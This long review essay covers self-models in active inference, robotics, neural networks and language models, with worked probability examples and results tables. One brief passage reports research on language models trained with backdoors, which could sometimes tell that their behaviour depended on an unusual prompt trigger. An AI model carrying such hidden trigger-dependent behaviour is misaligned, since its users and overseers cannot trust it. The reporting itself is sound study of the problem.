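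A person walking down a street notices that the smell of bread is getting stronger. She might be approaching a bakery, or the wind might have changed. To tell these apart, she needs a variable for her own movement as well as one for the bakery. She can then stop walking and see whether the smell keeps getting stronger.

Biologists might discover that bacteria represent their own swimming, but the persistence of bacteria would not show it. Even the one-variable model may exist only in an observer's description, as with the thermostat in the previous section. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) treats a brain's generative model as an interpretation of the brain's dynamics, and suggests that a signalling pathway in *E. coli* could play the part of a brain.

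Some proponents move from self-evidencing to self-modelling too quickly. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* (Limanowski and Blankenburg, 2013) cites Conant and Ashby's theorem in support of Friston's phrase "I model myself as existing". But that theorem requires only that a regulator have one response to each event, which a heater can do without representing itself.

### Four ways to put an agent in its own model

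The simplest addition to an agent's model is a variable for the state of its body. The agent gets evidence about this state through interoception, the sensing of the body's interior. *The role of interoceptive inference in theory of mind* gives heart rate, blood pressure and temperature as examples. Someone who feels cold may be in a cold room or may be starting a fever. If her model had a variable only for the room, she would attribute every chill to the room. Adding a variable for her body lets her compare the two explanations. A wall thermometer reading 22 degrees would then favour the fever.

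Sel (2014) explains in *Predictive codes of interoception, emotion, and the self* that when bodily signals differ from what an agent predicts, it can revise the prediction or change its body. Seth and Friston (2016) propose in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* that autonomic reflexes, which control functions such as heart rate and sweating, produce these bodily changes. Predictions from a model of the body and its surroundings drive these reflexes, much as predictions drive the reflexes that move an elbow. An agent with such a model can prepare for a need before it arises. For example, its heart can speed up before a climb, when its muscles are not yet short of oxygen.

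An agent's model can also include a variable for what caused a sensation, with the agent itself as one possible cause. *Building and Understanding the Minimal Self* distinguishes the sense of ownership, that this body part is mine, from the sense of agency, that I produced this outcome. If someone lifts my arm, I feel that the arm is mine but not that I moved it. The variable lets the agent distinguish outcomes it produced from those with other causes.

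Limanowski and Blankenburg's main evidence is the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter hides a participant's hand, places a dummy hand in view and touches both at the same time. Many participants come to feel the touch on the dummy. The brain can explain what it sees and feels in two ways. Either the seen and felt touches are in different places, or both are on the participant's own hand. The second explanation is false, but it accounts for the timing of the touches, which would otherwise be surprising.

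Participants then judge their real hand to be several centimetres closer to the dummy than it is, but not at the dummy's position. This is still compatible with Limanowski and Blankenburg's description of predictive coding as a "winner takes all" strategy, in which the best explanation replaces its rivals, if the brain first settles on one hand and then estimates its position from both senses. If the dummy is 15 centimetres from the real hand and the felt position has four times the precision of the seen one, the weighted average is 3 centimetres from the real hand, towards the dummy.

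An agent can also represent itself as the cause of possible futures. Its model then needs a variable for its policy and must cover future time steps, because an action's results come after it. Friston calls this "temporal thickness" and compares a virus with a vegan. Viruses adapt through selection between viruses, since some leave more copies than others. A vegan can imagine several dinners and choose one, so the selection takes place within a single agent. She can reject a dinner she has never tasted and consider what would happen if she did something she doesn't intend to do.

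Not all simulated agents have this ability. In their 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues describe a simulation of handwriting as a compelling case of self-evidencing but an incomplete account of sentient behaviour, and they go on to add planning. The animal at the junction did have what Friston asks for, since its model contained its own position and the plans open to it.

Friston argues that any system with a model of the future must choose actions that minimise expected surprise, because a system that did otherwise could not exist. But persistence requires at most that surprise stay low on average, and a virus achieves that without expecting anything. He also concludes that planning implies self-consciousness, "because I am the author of my actions". But an agent can be the author of its actions without representing itself as their author. Elsewhere he sets a stricter condition, that the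 agent's model must distinguish the agent from others. An animal alone in a maze can plan without making that distinction, because nothing else in the maze could have caused its movements.

The last addition is a variable for the agent's own inference. Most simple models fix the precision of sensations and expectations in advance. If the agent instead has beliefs about precision, it has beliefs about how far to trust its other beliefs, which is a form of metacognition. In a model by Casper Hesp and colleagues, the agent's confidence in its own plans rises and falls, and Hesp relates these changes to feeling good or bad. In a model by Lars Sandved-Smith and colleagues, the agent infers whether its attention is on its task or has wandered.

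Suppose a proofreader is reading a smudged letter that can only be one of two letters. She identifies such letters correctly 90% of the time when concentrating and 60% when her mind has wandered, and she considers both conditions equally likely. She reads the letter twice, and her readings disagree. The chance of a disagreement is 18% if she was concentrating and 48% if she was not, so by Bayes' rule there is a 73% probability that her mind had wandered. Because she models her own attention, she can conclude that she should concentrate and look again, whereas an agent without such a model would conclude only that the letter was hard to read.

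Friston calls a change in belief that involves no outward movement "mental action", and thinks a hierarchical model makes it possible. The higher levels receive only summaries of the beliefs below them, such as an average and its precision, and can in turn influence those beliefs. However, a variable for precision is part of a self-model only if it concerns something about the agent, such as its attention. A variable for how much fog reduces the reliability of sight, for example, represents the weather rather than the agent.

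### Agents that do not know what they did

An agent has to infer its own actions if its motor cortex only predicts the position of an elbow and leaves the movement to a reflex. The motor cortex then never specifies how hard the muscles pull, so the agent can infer this only from sensory signals from the arm.

Many theories of motor control avoid the problem with an efference copy, a duplicate of the motor command that the brain uses to predict the sensations its own movement will cause. Classical active inference follows a rival approach, referent control, in which the brain sets a target position and needs no duplicate. The mathematics then treats the agent's real actions as part of the environment, and the agent's model contains only a guess about them.

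*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares action-aware and action-unaware agents in simulation. An action-aware agent has a record of its past actions and only has to choose what to do next. An action-unaware agent treats each policy as a sequence of actions spanning the whole episode. At each step it estimates how well each sequence explains its observations so far, and combines this with the expected free energy of continuing that sequence.

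The researchers trained ten agents of each kind in two small mazes. The agents could see where they were and knew which location they preferred, but they had to learn how their actions would move them.

| | T-maze | 3 × 3 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 4 | 5 |
| Episodes | 100 | 180 |
| Possible policies | 64 | 256 |
| Success of action-aware agents | Consistent from episode 33, with a few lapses | All ten first succeed at episode 37 |
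| Success of action-unaware agents | All ten succeed from episode 36, but more mistakes overall | All ten first succeed at episode 38 |

After reaching 100% success in the grid, both groups fell below 50% in some episodes, and the action-unaware agents fell further. From about episode 60, both mostly stayed above 60%. By the end, the action-unaware agents gave roughly equal probability to all six of the best routes. But in both groups, some poorer policies became more probable than the best ones. The researchers leave this for future work to explain.

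An agent that doesn't know its own actions takes much longer to compute its beliefs. An action-aware agent updates one set of beliefs about its past, so the work grows with the number of past steps, *n*. An action-unaware agent needs a separate set for each of *m* policies, so the work grows with *n* × *m*. For four past steps in the grid, the action-aware agent updates 4 beliefs and the action-unaware agent updates 1,024. An episode of ten steps would have 262,144 policies, since the agent chooses among four actions at every step but the last. The researchers say this amount of computation currently prevents action-unaware agents from scaling to larger simulations, and suggest sampling the policies instead of checking every one.

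The similar success rates show that an agent can succeed in a small maze about as often without a record of its actions, but not that animals lack such a record. The mazes also made actions easy to infer. Once an agent has learned what its actions do, it can tell that it went left by seeing itself move one square to the left. An animal in the dark or on a moving boat would find this much harder. Nothing else could move the agents, so they never had to work out whether they had caused a movement.

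### "Strange" systems and the fish

The action-unaware agent resembles what Friston and colleagues call a "strange" thing, whose internal states have no direct access to its actions. In an ordinary active system, internal states encode a belief about external states given sensory and active states, p(η | s, a). In a strange thing, they encode a joint belief about external and active states given only sensory states, p(η, a | s).

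*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) describes the internal states of such a system as minimising a "generalised" free energy, which includes the prior belief that the system will act to keep its expected free energy low. The system's actions minimise ordinary variational free energy, so they bring about the predicted sensations. To an observer, the system appears to plan. The paper says only that the system *looks as if* it infers, since nobody outside can observe its internal states directly.

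The definition also requires random fluctuations in the system's own states to be negligible, and each sensory history to have a different most likely internal history. These conditions are restrictive, but they do not require much intelligence. For example, a heating controller might have a setting that smoothly follows a thermometer, and open a radiator valve by the same amount without getting any signal back from the valve. If noise is negligible, the controller seems to qualify as strange, and its setting would count as a belief about its own valve.

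The paper's example is a fish looking for food. An observer sees the fish hunting, but on this account the fish believes that the water happens to carry it to where food enters its mouth. It moves because its reflexes make that belief come true, and it does not know that it is the agent. According to the paper, though, a fish could learn which of its internal signals precede which sensations, and so discover that it can control them.

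This example is hard to reconcile with the paper's earlier statement that strange things have "a sense of selfhood". The fish has a belief about its own movements, but does not believe that they are its own. The philosopher John Perry described a similar case. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He already had beliefs about himself, but he stopped to fix the bag only after he realised they were about him. A strange system therefore has room for a self-model, but need not have one. The paper suggests that agents may need a further layer, beliefs about precision, to recognise their actions as their own.

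### Is that my hand?

Suppose a woman puts her hand under a cover and watches a screen that shows either a live picture of her own hand or a recording of someone else's. The experimenter has told her that one trial in five shows her own, so her prior that the hand is hers is 20%. Each second she lifts her index or middle finger at random. The live picture sometimes fails, so if the hand is hers, the finger that lifts on the screen matches the one she lifted 95% of the time. If the hand is someone else's, the fingers match half the time by chance. Each match therefore multiplies the odds that the hand is hers by 1.9, and each mismatch divides them by 10.

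| What she has seen | Probability that the hand is hers |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One match | 32% |
| Three matches | 63% |
| Five matches | 86% |
| Five matches, then one mismatch | 38% |

With a prior of 50%, five matches would have raised the probability that the hand was hers to 96%. The hand's appearance also matters. If it wears a ring that is 100 times more likely on a stranger's hand than on hers, five matches leave that probability at only 6%. Limanowski and Blankenburg report a similar constraint in the rubber hand illusion, which works only with objects that could plausibly be a hand.

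Her choice of movement determines how much she learns. Suppose she had tapped her fingers in a common, regular pattern, so that a stranger's hand matched hers 90% of the time. Five matches would then raise the probability only from 20% to 25%. An agent that values information should therefore move irregularly, even if it has no other reason to move. Participants in the rubber hand experiment normally have to keep still. Limanowski and Blankenburg expect that participants would otherwise move to test the dummy, and cite studies in which the illusion vanished once participants saw that the dummy did not move as they intended.

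The calculation assumes that she knows which finger she lifted. If her hand is numb and she identifies the finger correctly only 80% of the time, the screen will match her belief 77% of the time when the hand is hers. After five matches, the probability that the hand is hers is then 68% instead of 86%. An efference copy would help, since it does not depend on feeling in the hand. An agent without one is less certain what it did, which makes it harder to tell what is its own.

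### Is a variable called "self" a self?

A programmer could rename the two causes in this example "A" and "B" without changing any of the probabilities, so a variable's name does not make it represent the agent. A hospital monitor can track a patient's temperature and heart rate, the same variables the patient's own brain might use, without having a self-model.

The best reply is that the variable represents the agent because its evidence comes from the agent's body, the agent can test it by moving, and it affects what the agent protects. People who experience the rubber hand illusion react with fear when someone threatens the rubber hand, and in one study their real hand cooled. These reactions suggest that "this hand is mine" is more than a label in their model. The monitor fails this three-part test because it has no body of its own to protect, and the fish fails part of it because it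 does not use its movements to find out what it controls.

Limanowski and Blankenburg draw on a more radical reply by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that there are no selves, only systems that identify with the content of their self-models. On this view, the objection requires something that does not exist. But one can accept the account of what the variable does without accepting Metzinger's conclusion. The next section discusses the separate question of whether having such a variable is enough for an experience of being someone.

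### Does modelling one's own modelling ever end?

An agent that models its own inference seems to need a model of that modelling too, and so on without end. Limanowski and Blankenburg answer with Metzinger's notion of transparency. We experience what our self-model represents but not the processes that produce it, so we do not recognise it as a model. They also quote Friston and colleagues, who say that to conceive of being me would take "the number of recursions I can physically entertain, plus one".

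Transparency describes where the regress stops better than it explains why. A simpler explanation is that a self-model can leave things out. The proofreader modelled her attention as one variable with two values, and she did not need to model how she inferred it. Any finite system has a highest level that no other level represents, which in Limanowski and Blankenburg's diagram is the minimal self. As a result, errors at the highest level can go unnoticed. If the proofreader wrongly believed that she was always alert, she would blame every disagreement on the smudge.

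### Could other theories explain the same evidence?

Most of the evidence does not favour active inference over its rivals. In forward-model theories, the brain uses a copy of the motor command, called an efference copy, to predict the sensations its movement will cause, and treats sensations that match as its own. Such a theory would give much the same answer about the hand on the screen, but it has more trouble with the rubber hand, because participants keep still and so have no motor command to copy. Limanowski and Blankenburg similarly say that in the free energy account any kind of sensation can contribute to the self-model. But an ordinary Bayesian theory of how the brain combines sight and touch would also explain the illusion, without claiming that the brain minimises free energy in everything it does.

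They consider it a strength that the free energy account is "relatively unconstrained". This makes the account easy to apply to many illusions and disorders, but also hard to refute, a complaint Sun and Firestone made about explanations of motivation. For example, Limanowski and Blankenburg connect failures of inference with delusions and with disturbances of agency in schizophrenia, but acknowledge that it is not yet clear whether low-level failures alone could cause these symptoms.

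Even the question of whether the brain keeps efference copies is hard to settle. If a person whose hand was numbed and hidden could say which finger she had just moved, her brain might have kept a copy of the command. But an action-unaware agent could also answer correctly, because it would have predicted the movement before making it. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* acknowledges that storing such predictions comes close to having an efference copy. To tell the theories apart, researchers would have to specify how long the brain keeps each signal and how precise the signal is, then measure how people's errors change when an experimenter secretly blocks or delays the movement.

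## Artificial systems that model themselves

Engineers have built robots that learn the shape of their own bodies, neural networks that predict their own activity, and language models that report on their own behaviour. Researchers can add or remove a machine's self-model and compare the results, which is hard to do with animals. Most of these projects do not draw on active inference, so they mainly test what self-models do, independently of any theory about them.

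### Robots that learn their own bodies

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University described a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but no description of how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. To explain the reading, a program generated 15 candidate self-models, simulated bodies with different arrangements of limbs. The program then searched for the movement for which the candidates' predicted tilts differed most, and the robot performed it. After 16 rounds, the robot used the best candidate to plan how to walk forward.

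If all 15 candidates predict that lifting a front leg will tilt the body to the left, lifting it would teach the robot nothing. If eight candidates predict that lifting a hind leg will tilt the body to the left and seven predict a tilt to the right, the result will rule out about half of them. When the candidates are equally probable, the expected information gain is 0 nats for lifting the front leg and 0.69 nats for lifting the hind leg. Searching for disagreement therefore serves much the same purpose as the information term in expected free energy, although Bongard and his colleagues did not use active inference.

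The experiment compared the method with two others that chose movements at random, running each 30 times with 16 movements per run. The robot that chose its own experiments found the correct arrangement of limbs more often, and its final models were more accurate on average.

When the lower part of one leg broke off, the robot resumed modelling, inferred that the leg had become shorter and planned a new gait. The researchers made this easier by keeping the arrangement of limbs in the model fixed after the damage and letting only their sizes change. The robot's actual gait differed somewhat from the simulated one, probably because friction is hard to predict. Even so, recovering by physical trial and error would normally have taken hundreds or thousands of attempts.

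A damaged robot can learn more about its body from exploratory movements, but these can make the damage worse. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), the robot therefore keeps using the gait designed for its healthy body. A program compares readings from the robot's motion sensor with simulations of the same gait under different combinations of lost or faulty limbs.

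Other recent robots learn about their own bodies by watching themselves. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid that can pick out its own body among several by finding the one that moves when it issues a command. It then builds a three-dimensional model of that body, which it uses to reach for things, plan around obstacles and imitate people.

Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, point out that a model can fit a robot's appearance well and still be wrong about its joints. They therefore combined images and joint readings with a few measurements of the position of the arm's end, and used these to locate the axis of each joint. On a real six-joint arm, the resulting model predicted the position of the arm's end with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with an error of 11.7 millimetres for a calibrated version of the arm's standard model.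 In simulation, the method also produced a model accurate enough for a twelve-joint robot to walk.

Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found in *Robust Visual Embodiment* that blurred or noisy images and cluttered backgrounds made existing visual self-models worse at predicting a robot's shape, planning its movements and recovering from damage. Cleaning the images and separating the robot from its background brought performance almost back to normal.

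### A robot in front of a mirror

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) used active inference in *Robot self/other distinction*. Their humanoid robot, TIAGo, waved its hand from side to side in front of a mirror and had to decide whether the moving hand it saw was its own, without using the hand's appearance.

The robot's model predicted the angles of its seven arm joints and the position of its hand in the camera image. The robot used the differences between predicted and actual sensations to update its estimate of the joint angles and to move its arm, as active inference requires. At first it could not predict where the hand in the mirror would appear. It then spent about ten seconds training a neural network on the relation between its joint angles and what it saw. If the predictions became accurate, it accumulated evidence that the hand was its own. A second network, trained beforehand, judged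 whether the motion in the image was the kind that the robot's arm movements usually caused.

The robot waved with random pauses, which made accidental matches unlikely, just as irregular finger movements helped the woman watching a hand on a screen. Lanillos and colleagues tested it ten times in each of ten positions in front of the mirror, and it recognised itself in all 100 trials. In another 100 trials, it faced a robot of the same model that made the same movements with different pauses, and it never mistook that robot for itself. It also correctly judged that a person who tried to copy its movements was not itself.

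By the three-part test from the previous section, TIAGo had part of a self-model. Its evidence came from its own body, and it tested that evidence by moving, but the result did not affect anything it protected. Lanillos and colleagues note that it would have accepted another hand as its own if that hand moved in perfect synchrony with it. The robot also could not pass the usual mirror test for animals, in which the animal sees a mark on its reflection and touches the same place on its own body, because it had not learned how touch relates to the reflection.

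The experiment shows that active inference can form part of a working system for self-recognition, but not that the theory improved the system. The designers trained the neural network by a standard method, with the active inference updates switched off, and added the final decision about self or other as a separate step. To test the theory's contribution, researchers could give the same camera images and joint readings to a conventional method for estimating the arm's position and compare the two error rates.

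### Networks that predict their own activity

A self-model can also represent a system's internal processing. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained neural networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews. Some of the networks also had to predict the activity of their own hidden units, the units between input and output. Training lowered this quantity:

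L = w_c × (classification error) + w_s × (average squared error in predicting hidden activity)

The weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. A network can lower the second error by predicting its activity better or by making its activity easier to predict. Suppose a hidden unit has an activity of 2 for half the images and 8 for the rest, and the network always predicts 5. The average squared error is 9. If training moves the two values to 4 and 6, the error falls to 1, even though the network still predicts 5.

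Premakumar and colleagues measured the complexity of each network in two ways. They calculated the spread of the connection strengths in the final layer, since connections close to zero contribute little, and they estimated the real log canonical threshold, which can be read as the number of dimensions a network effectively uses. Before measuring, they removed the outputs that made the self-predictions so that all the networks had the same structure.

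Both measures were lower with self-prediction on all three tasks. The second also fell further as the weight on self-prediction, w_s, increased, except in some small networks where w_s was so high that they failed to learn the digits. Accuracy otherwise changed little, with a slight gain on film reviews. The estimates of the second measure depend on settings that the researchers chose partly by inspecting graphs, so the consistent direction of the change is more informative than its exact size.

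Shrinking the activity, as in the example, cannot explain everything, because the final layer would need stronger connections to give equally confident answers from weaker hidden activity, but its connections became weaker. Another objection is that the final layer of the digit network receives the activity it has to predict, so it could succeed by copying its input. In *self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post about the work, the researchers reply that the layer moved towards copying but never reached it, and that predicting earlier layers had similar effects. Copying is therefore an incomplete explanation, but a layer that nearly copies its input has only a very limited model of itself.

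The post also distinguishes self-prediction from weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every connection towards zero. In a simple layer, self-prediction pulls the connections towards copying the layer's input, most strongly along the directions in which activity varies most. The derivation of this result treats activity as fixed, so it leaves out the most interesting part of the hypothesis, that networks change their activity to make it predictable. Training matched networks with weight decay alone would show more directly whether self-prediction has any effect beyond weight decay.

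Premakumar and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that if a network is easier for itself to predict, it should also be easier for others to predict, and so a better partner. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested a related idea with attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some parts of an image more influence than others. Some of their networks had an attention schema, a learned ability to predict their own attention. Other networks then had to tell real records of attention from scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

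| Network that produced the attention | Judge with a schema | Judge without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| With a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the judging network a schema helped, but giving one to the network being judged made much more difference. In a second task, pairs of networks painted an image together and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.91 when only one had a schema and 1.76 when neither did. Networks with schemas were no better at ordinary image classification, which suggests that the schema did not simply make them more capable overall.

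However, the networks with schemas also had a component that switched some of their attention off completely, and the judges saw the attention after this step. Sparse attention might be easier to tell from a scrambled version whether or not the network predicts it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping that component and removing the training in self-prediction. Farrell and colleagues did not measure complexity, and two of the three researchers had worked on the earlier experiment, so their result extends the hypothesis but does not independently replicate the fall in complexity.

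*From Prediction to Self* (2026) tested how long a self-representation lasts. It used an extra training objective to make small networks encode whether they were currently acting. In one group, the network's actions affected what it sensed next, so this information helped it predict. After the researchers removed the extra objective, a decoder could still read the information from those networks with 94.9% accuracy. In the control group, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 53.9%, close to chance. The paper attributes the difference to a "selection pressure" in favour of useful self-representations. But the researchers had also frozen the networks' parameters, so the control networks cannot have unlearned anything, and the difference must lie in how the networks' activity developed as they ran.

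### What language models can report about themselves

Language models learn from text in which people often describe themselves, so a fluent self-description is not evidence of a self-model. A useful test is to compare the description with a fact about the model that could not have been in its training text.

In January 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues tested whether language models could describe behaviours they had learned through further training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in which the answer was always the riskier gamble, without describing this tendency. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model described itself with words such as "bold", whereas a model trained on safe choices described itself as cautious. Models trained to write insecure code could report that their code was insecure. Some models had a backdoor, a behaviour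 that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. These models were more likely than comparison models to report that their behaviour depended on something unusual in the prompt, although they generally could not state the trigger.

These reports concern the model's own tendencies to act, so they come closest to the kind of self-model in which an agent represents itself as a cause of future events. But a single change from the training might have made both risky choices and the word "bold" more likely. The report would then be accurate without the model using a separate representation of its behaviour.

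Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald used a stricter control in 2025. If a model has special access to its own states, its answers about itself should match its own behaviour better than they match the behaviour of a very similar model. They asked 21 open models about grammar and likely words, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to sentences and words. They found no sign of special access.

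In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported an experiment in which he recorded the pattern of a model's internal activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It did this before writing anything related to the concept, so it was not just inferring the injection from its own text. When there was no injection, it almost never claimed to notice one. The injections also did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

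This is evidence that one system from 2025 had a narrow and unreliable model of its internal states, and later systems may differ. Other reports by language models about themselves are plainly wrong. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, because it had learned to explain addition from human explanations.

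None of these experiments depends on free energy. Active inference can describe the reports as inferences about the model's own hidden states, but this description did not predict which reports would be accurate. The next section discusses whether language models count as active inference agents.

### Could a self-model make a machine conscious?

Some theories tie consciousness to self-modelling. Michael Graziano, who took part in both of the 2024 network experiments, developed attention schema theory, which holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of its body. In 2025, Ruben Laukkonen, Friston and Shamil Chandaria proposed an active inference account in which consciousness requires a unified model of the world that is fed back throughout the system, so that the system also represents its own modelling. If a theory like this is right, and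 consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of, a machine with a deep enough self-model could be conscious. The self-prediction post takes that possibility seriously and gives it as one reason for studying small networks, where investigating consciousness is preferable to having it emerge unpredictably in larger systems.

In 2024, the philosopher Wanja Wiese used the free energy principle to argue for a further condition. Even if the right computation is enough for consciousness, a computer might only simulate that computation. In an organism, the states that carry out the inference affect one another directly. In a conventional computer, memory is separate from the processor, so two simulated states can affect each other only through a third component that does not appear in the simulated system. Wiese proposes that this difference in causal flow could distinguish systems that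 replicate consciousness from those that only simulate it. Because his condition applies to hardware, two machines could run the same self-model and only one might meet the condition. A machine with a different architecture could also meet it without being alive.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. This fits his earlier work with Friston on how the brain predicts and regulates the body's internal state, since a living body has to keep regulating itself to survive. On this view, a better self-model would not bring a language model closer to having experiences, though it might make the model seem more conscious. Seth thinks even machines that only seem conscious are a bad idea, because people who believe their AI companions have feelings are easier to exploit.

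An ordinary laptop monitors its own temperature and processor load to control its fan, yet hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. Those who think self-models could be enough for consciousness therefore have to explain how deep a self-model must be and why that depth would produce experience. Seth's side, in turn, must explain what metabolism contributes that a machine could not get another way, especially since many living things, such as bacteria, may have no experiences.

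Present tests of self-modelling cannot show whether an artificial system is conscious. Lanillos and colleagues built their robot on the hypothesis that a system can pass part of the mirror test without being self-conscious. A system's reports of feelings are also weak evidence if it learned to talk from human writing. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that the chatbot LaMDA was conscious. Seth observes that Google dismissed him for breaching confidentiality, which does not show that he was wrong.

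### Comparing self-models with simpler methods

A machine with a self-model may not need it. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts robots that model their damaged bodies with robots that adjust their behaviour directly. Direct adjustment can work very well for a well-defined task, but it often relies on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulation of the healthy one. Self-modelling can handle much larger changes.

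In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026), a neural network disabled or altered its own components, measured the effect on its performance and learned to predict the effects of changes it had not yet tried. Some tests changed two components at once, because one may be a spare for the other, and the harm then appears only when both are removed. Over 30 runs, raising the number of these paired tests from 4 to 56 reduced the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. When Tomaszewski shuffled the records so that each test appeared with the wrong result, the error was more than five times as large as with the correct records.

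The network also reorganised itself better using these predictions than it did using random choices. But the predictions were not significantly better than a simpler policy that relied directly on the recorded results, and on a larger image-recognition network the method was no more robust than a direct search for repairs with the same budget. The method also did not reliably identify components that help only in combination. Trying to select the most informative tests worked no better than selecting tests at random, although it had worked better in Bongard's robot.

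The evidence for practical benefits of self-modelling is strongest in robots, where a self-model can guide recovery from unanticipated damage. In neural networks, self-prediction has produced simpler solutions on small tasks, and some language models can report certain facts about themselves more accurately than chance. It is still conjecture that self-modelling makes large systems more cooperative or easier to understand, or that it has any link to consciousness. Active inference offers a common vocabulary for these systems, but none of the experiments compares an active inference self-model with an equally well-trained alternative, so they provide no evidence that active inference produces better self-models.

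## Artificial agents built on active inference, and language models seen through it

Researchers have built programs that play video games by minimising expected free energy, and we can ask whether active inference improves their performance. Others have used the theory to describe language models, which engineers developed without it. In that case, we can ask whether the description predicts anything that other descriptions would not.

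### Scaling up the standard agent

The standard agent stores its model in tables of probabilities, which is practical for a maze but not for a video game. A 210-by-160 image has 33,600 pixels, so even in black and white there are 2^33,600 possible images. Listing every plan is also impossible, since three possible actions at each step give nearly two quadrillion 32-step plans.

Neural networks can replace the tables. One network turns an image directly into a belief about the hidden state, and another predicts how an action will change that state. Researchers call the step from image to belief amortised inference, because most of the computation happens during training and each later belief takes one quick calculation. According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), active inference agents often do about as well as classical reinforcement learning programs on standard benchmarks. But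 most of them still calculate expected free energy by looking ahead with a learned model, which is slow. Neural networks also need a lot of data, and they usually store a single value for each connection instead of a distribution, so the agent does not track how uncertain its own model is.

Another method keeps the probabilities but divides up the calculation. A factor graph represents a generative model as a network. Its nodes are the factors of the joint probability, such as p(o | s), and its links are the variables those factors share. Each node sends its neighbours messages summarising what its part of the model implies about a shared variable. Multiplying the messages that meet on a link gives the belief about that variable.

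Suppose a robot footballer's motion model puts the ball 10 metres away, with a variance of 4, and its camera puts the ball 12 metres away, with a variance of 1. Combining the two messages gives 11.6 metres, with a variance of 0.8. If the camera image arrives late, the robot can act on the motion model's message alone, with more uncertainty, and revise its belief afterwards.

De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, argues that this makes message passing well suited to robots. In his version, a node recalculates only when a new message reaches it, and the robot can interrupt the calculation at any time and use the current estimate. Performance should then decline gradually when time or battery power runs short. His argument is theoretical, and he presents no benchmark comparisons. Engineers also use message passing for other purposes, such as decoding noisy radio signals,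 so its advantages would not all be evidence for active inference.

### How AXIOM learns a game

AXIOM, short for Active eXpanding Inference with Object-centric Models, uses no neural networks. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, developed it largely at VERSES, a company where Friston also holds a post. It assumes that a scene consists of objects that move in simple ways and only occasionally affect one another. It learns four models on that basis:

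- The slot model divides the image into objects. It describes each pixel by colour and position, then assigns it to the object whose colour, location and size explain it best.
- The identity model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what AXIOM learns about one ball applies to every similar ball.
- The transition model is a shared stock of simple motions, such as falling or sliding. Each motion is a linear rule that gives an object's next state from its present one.
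- The recurrent model predicts which motion an object will follow and what reward will come. It uses the object's type and position, the nearest other object and the player's action.

Suppose a ball falls, hits a paddle and bounces. One linear rule fits the fall but not the bounce, which reverses the ball's vertical velocity, so AXIOM adds a second rule. The recurrent model then learns that the second rule applies when a ball is next to a paddle. AXIOM adds components to any of its four models when the existing ones give a new observation too low a probability.

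Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging pairs of components in the recurrent model and keeps a merger if free energy does not rise. Without merging, it would end up with a separate component for each event. For example, the ball may have dropped past the paddle at three places along the bottom of the screen, with a point lost each time. Merging the components for those events lets AXIOM predict a penalty anywhere along the bottom.

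To choose an action, AXIOM simulates up to 512 plans of 32 steps and takes the first action of the highest-scoring one. About half the plans are exploratory, and the rest favour actions from plans that recently scored well. A plan's score is its predicted game reward plus 0.1 times its expected information gain. The designers set this weight by hand, much as a reinforcement learning engineer would set an exploration bonus, even though writing preferences as probabilities was supposed to put reward and information in the same unit.

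### Scores and computing costs

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, ten games they designed with help from a large language model. The games have single-coloured objects, and people can learn them within minutes. They compared AXIOM with BBF, which learns without a world model, and Google DeepMind's DreamerV3, which learns a world model with neural networks. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each game from the images. The table gives the total reward over those steps, averaged over ten runs.

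| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

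The full version of AXIOM beat both competitors in six games, tied with one of them in Aviate and Jump, and did worse than both in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues state that it matched or beat both in every game, which does not fit their own figures. Another version beat both in all ten games, but its designers had to tune the distance at which objects interact.

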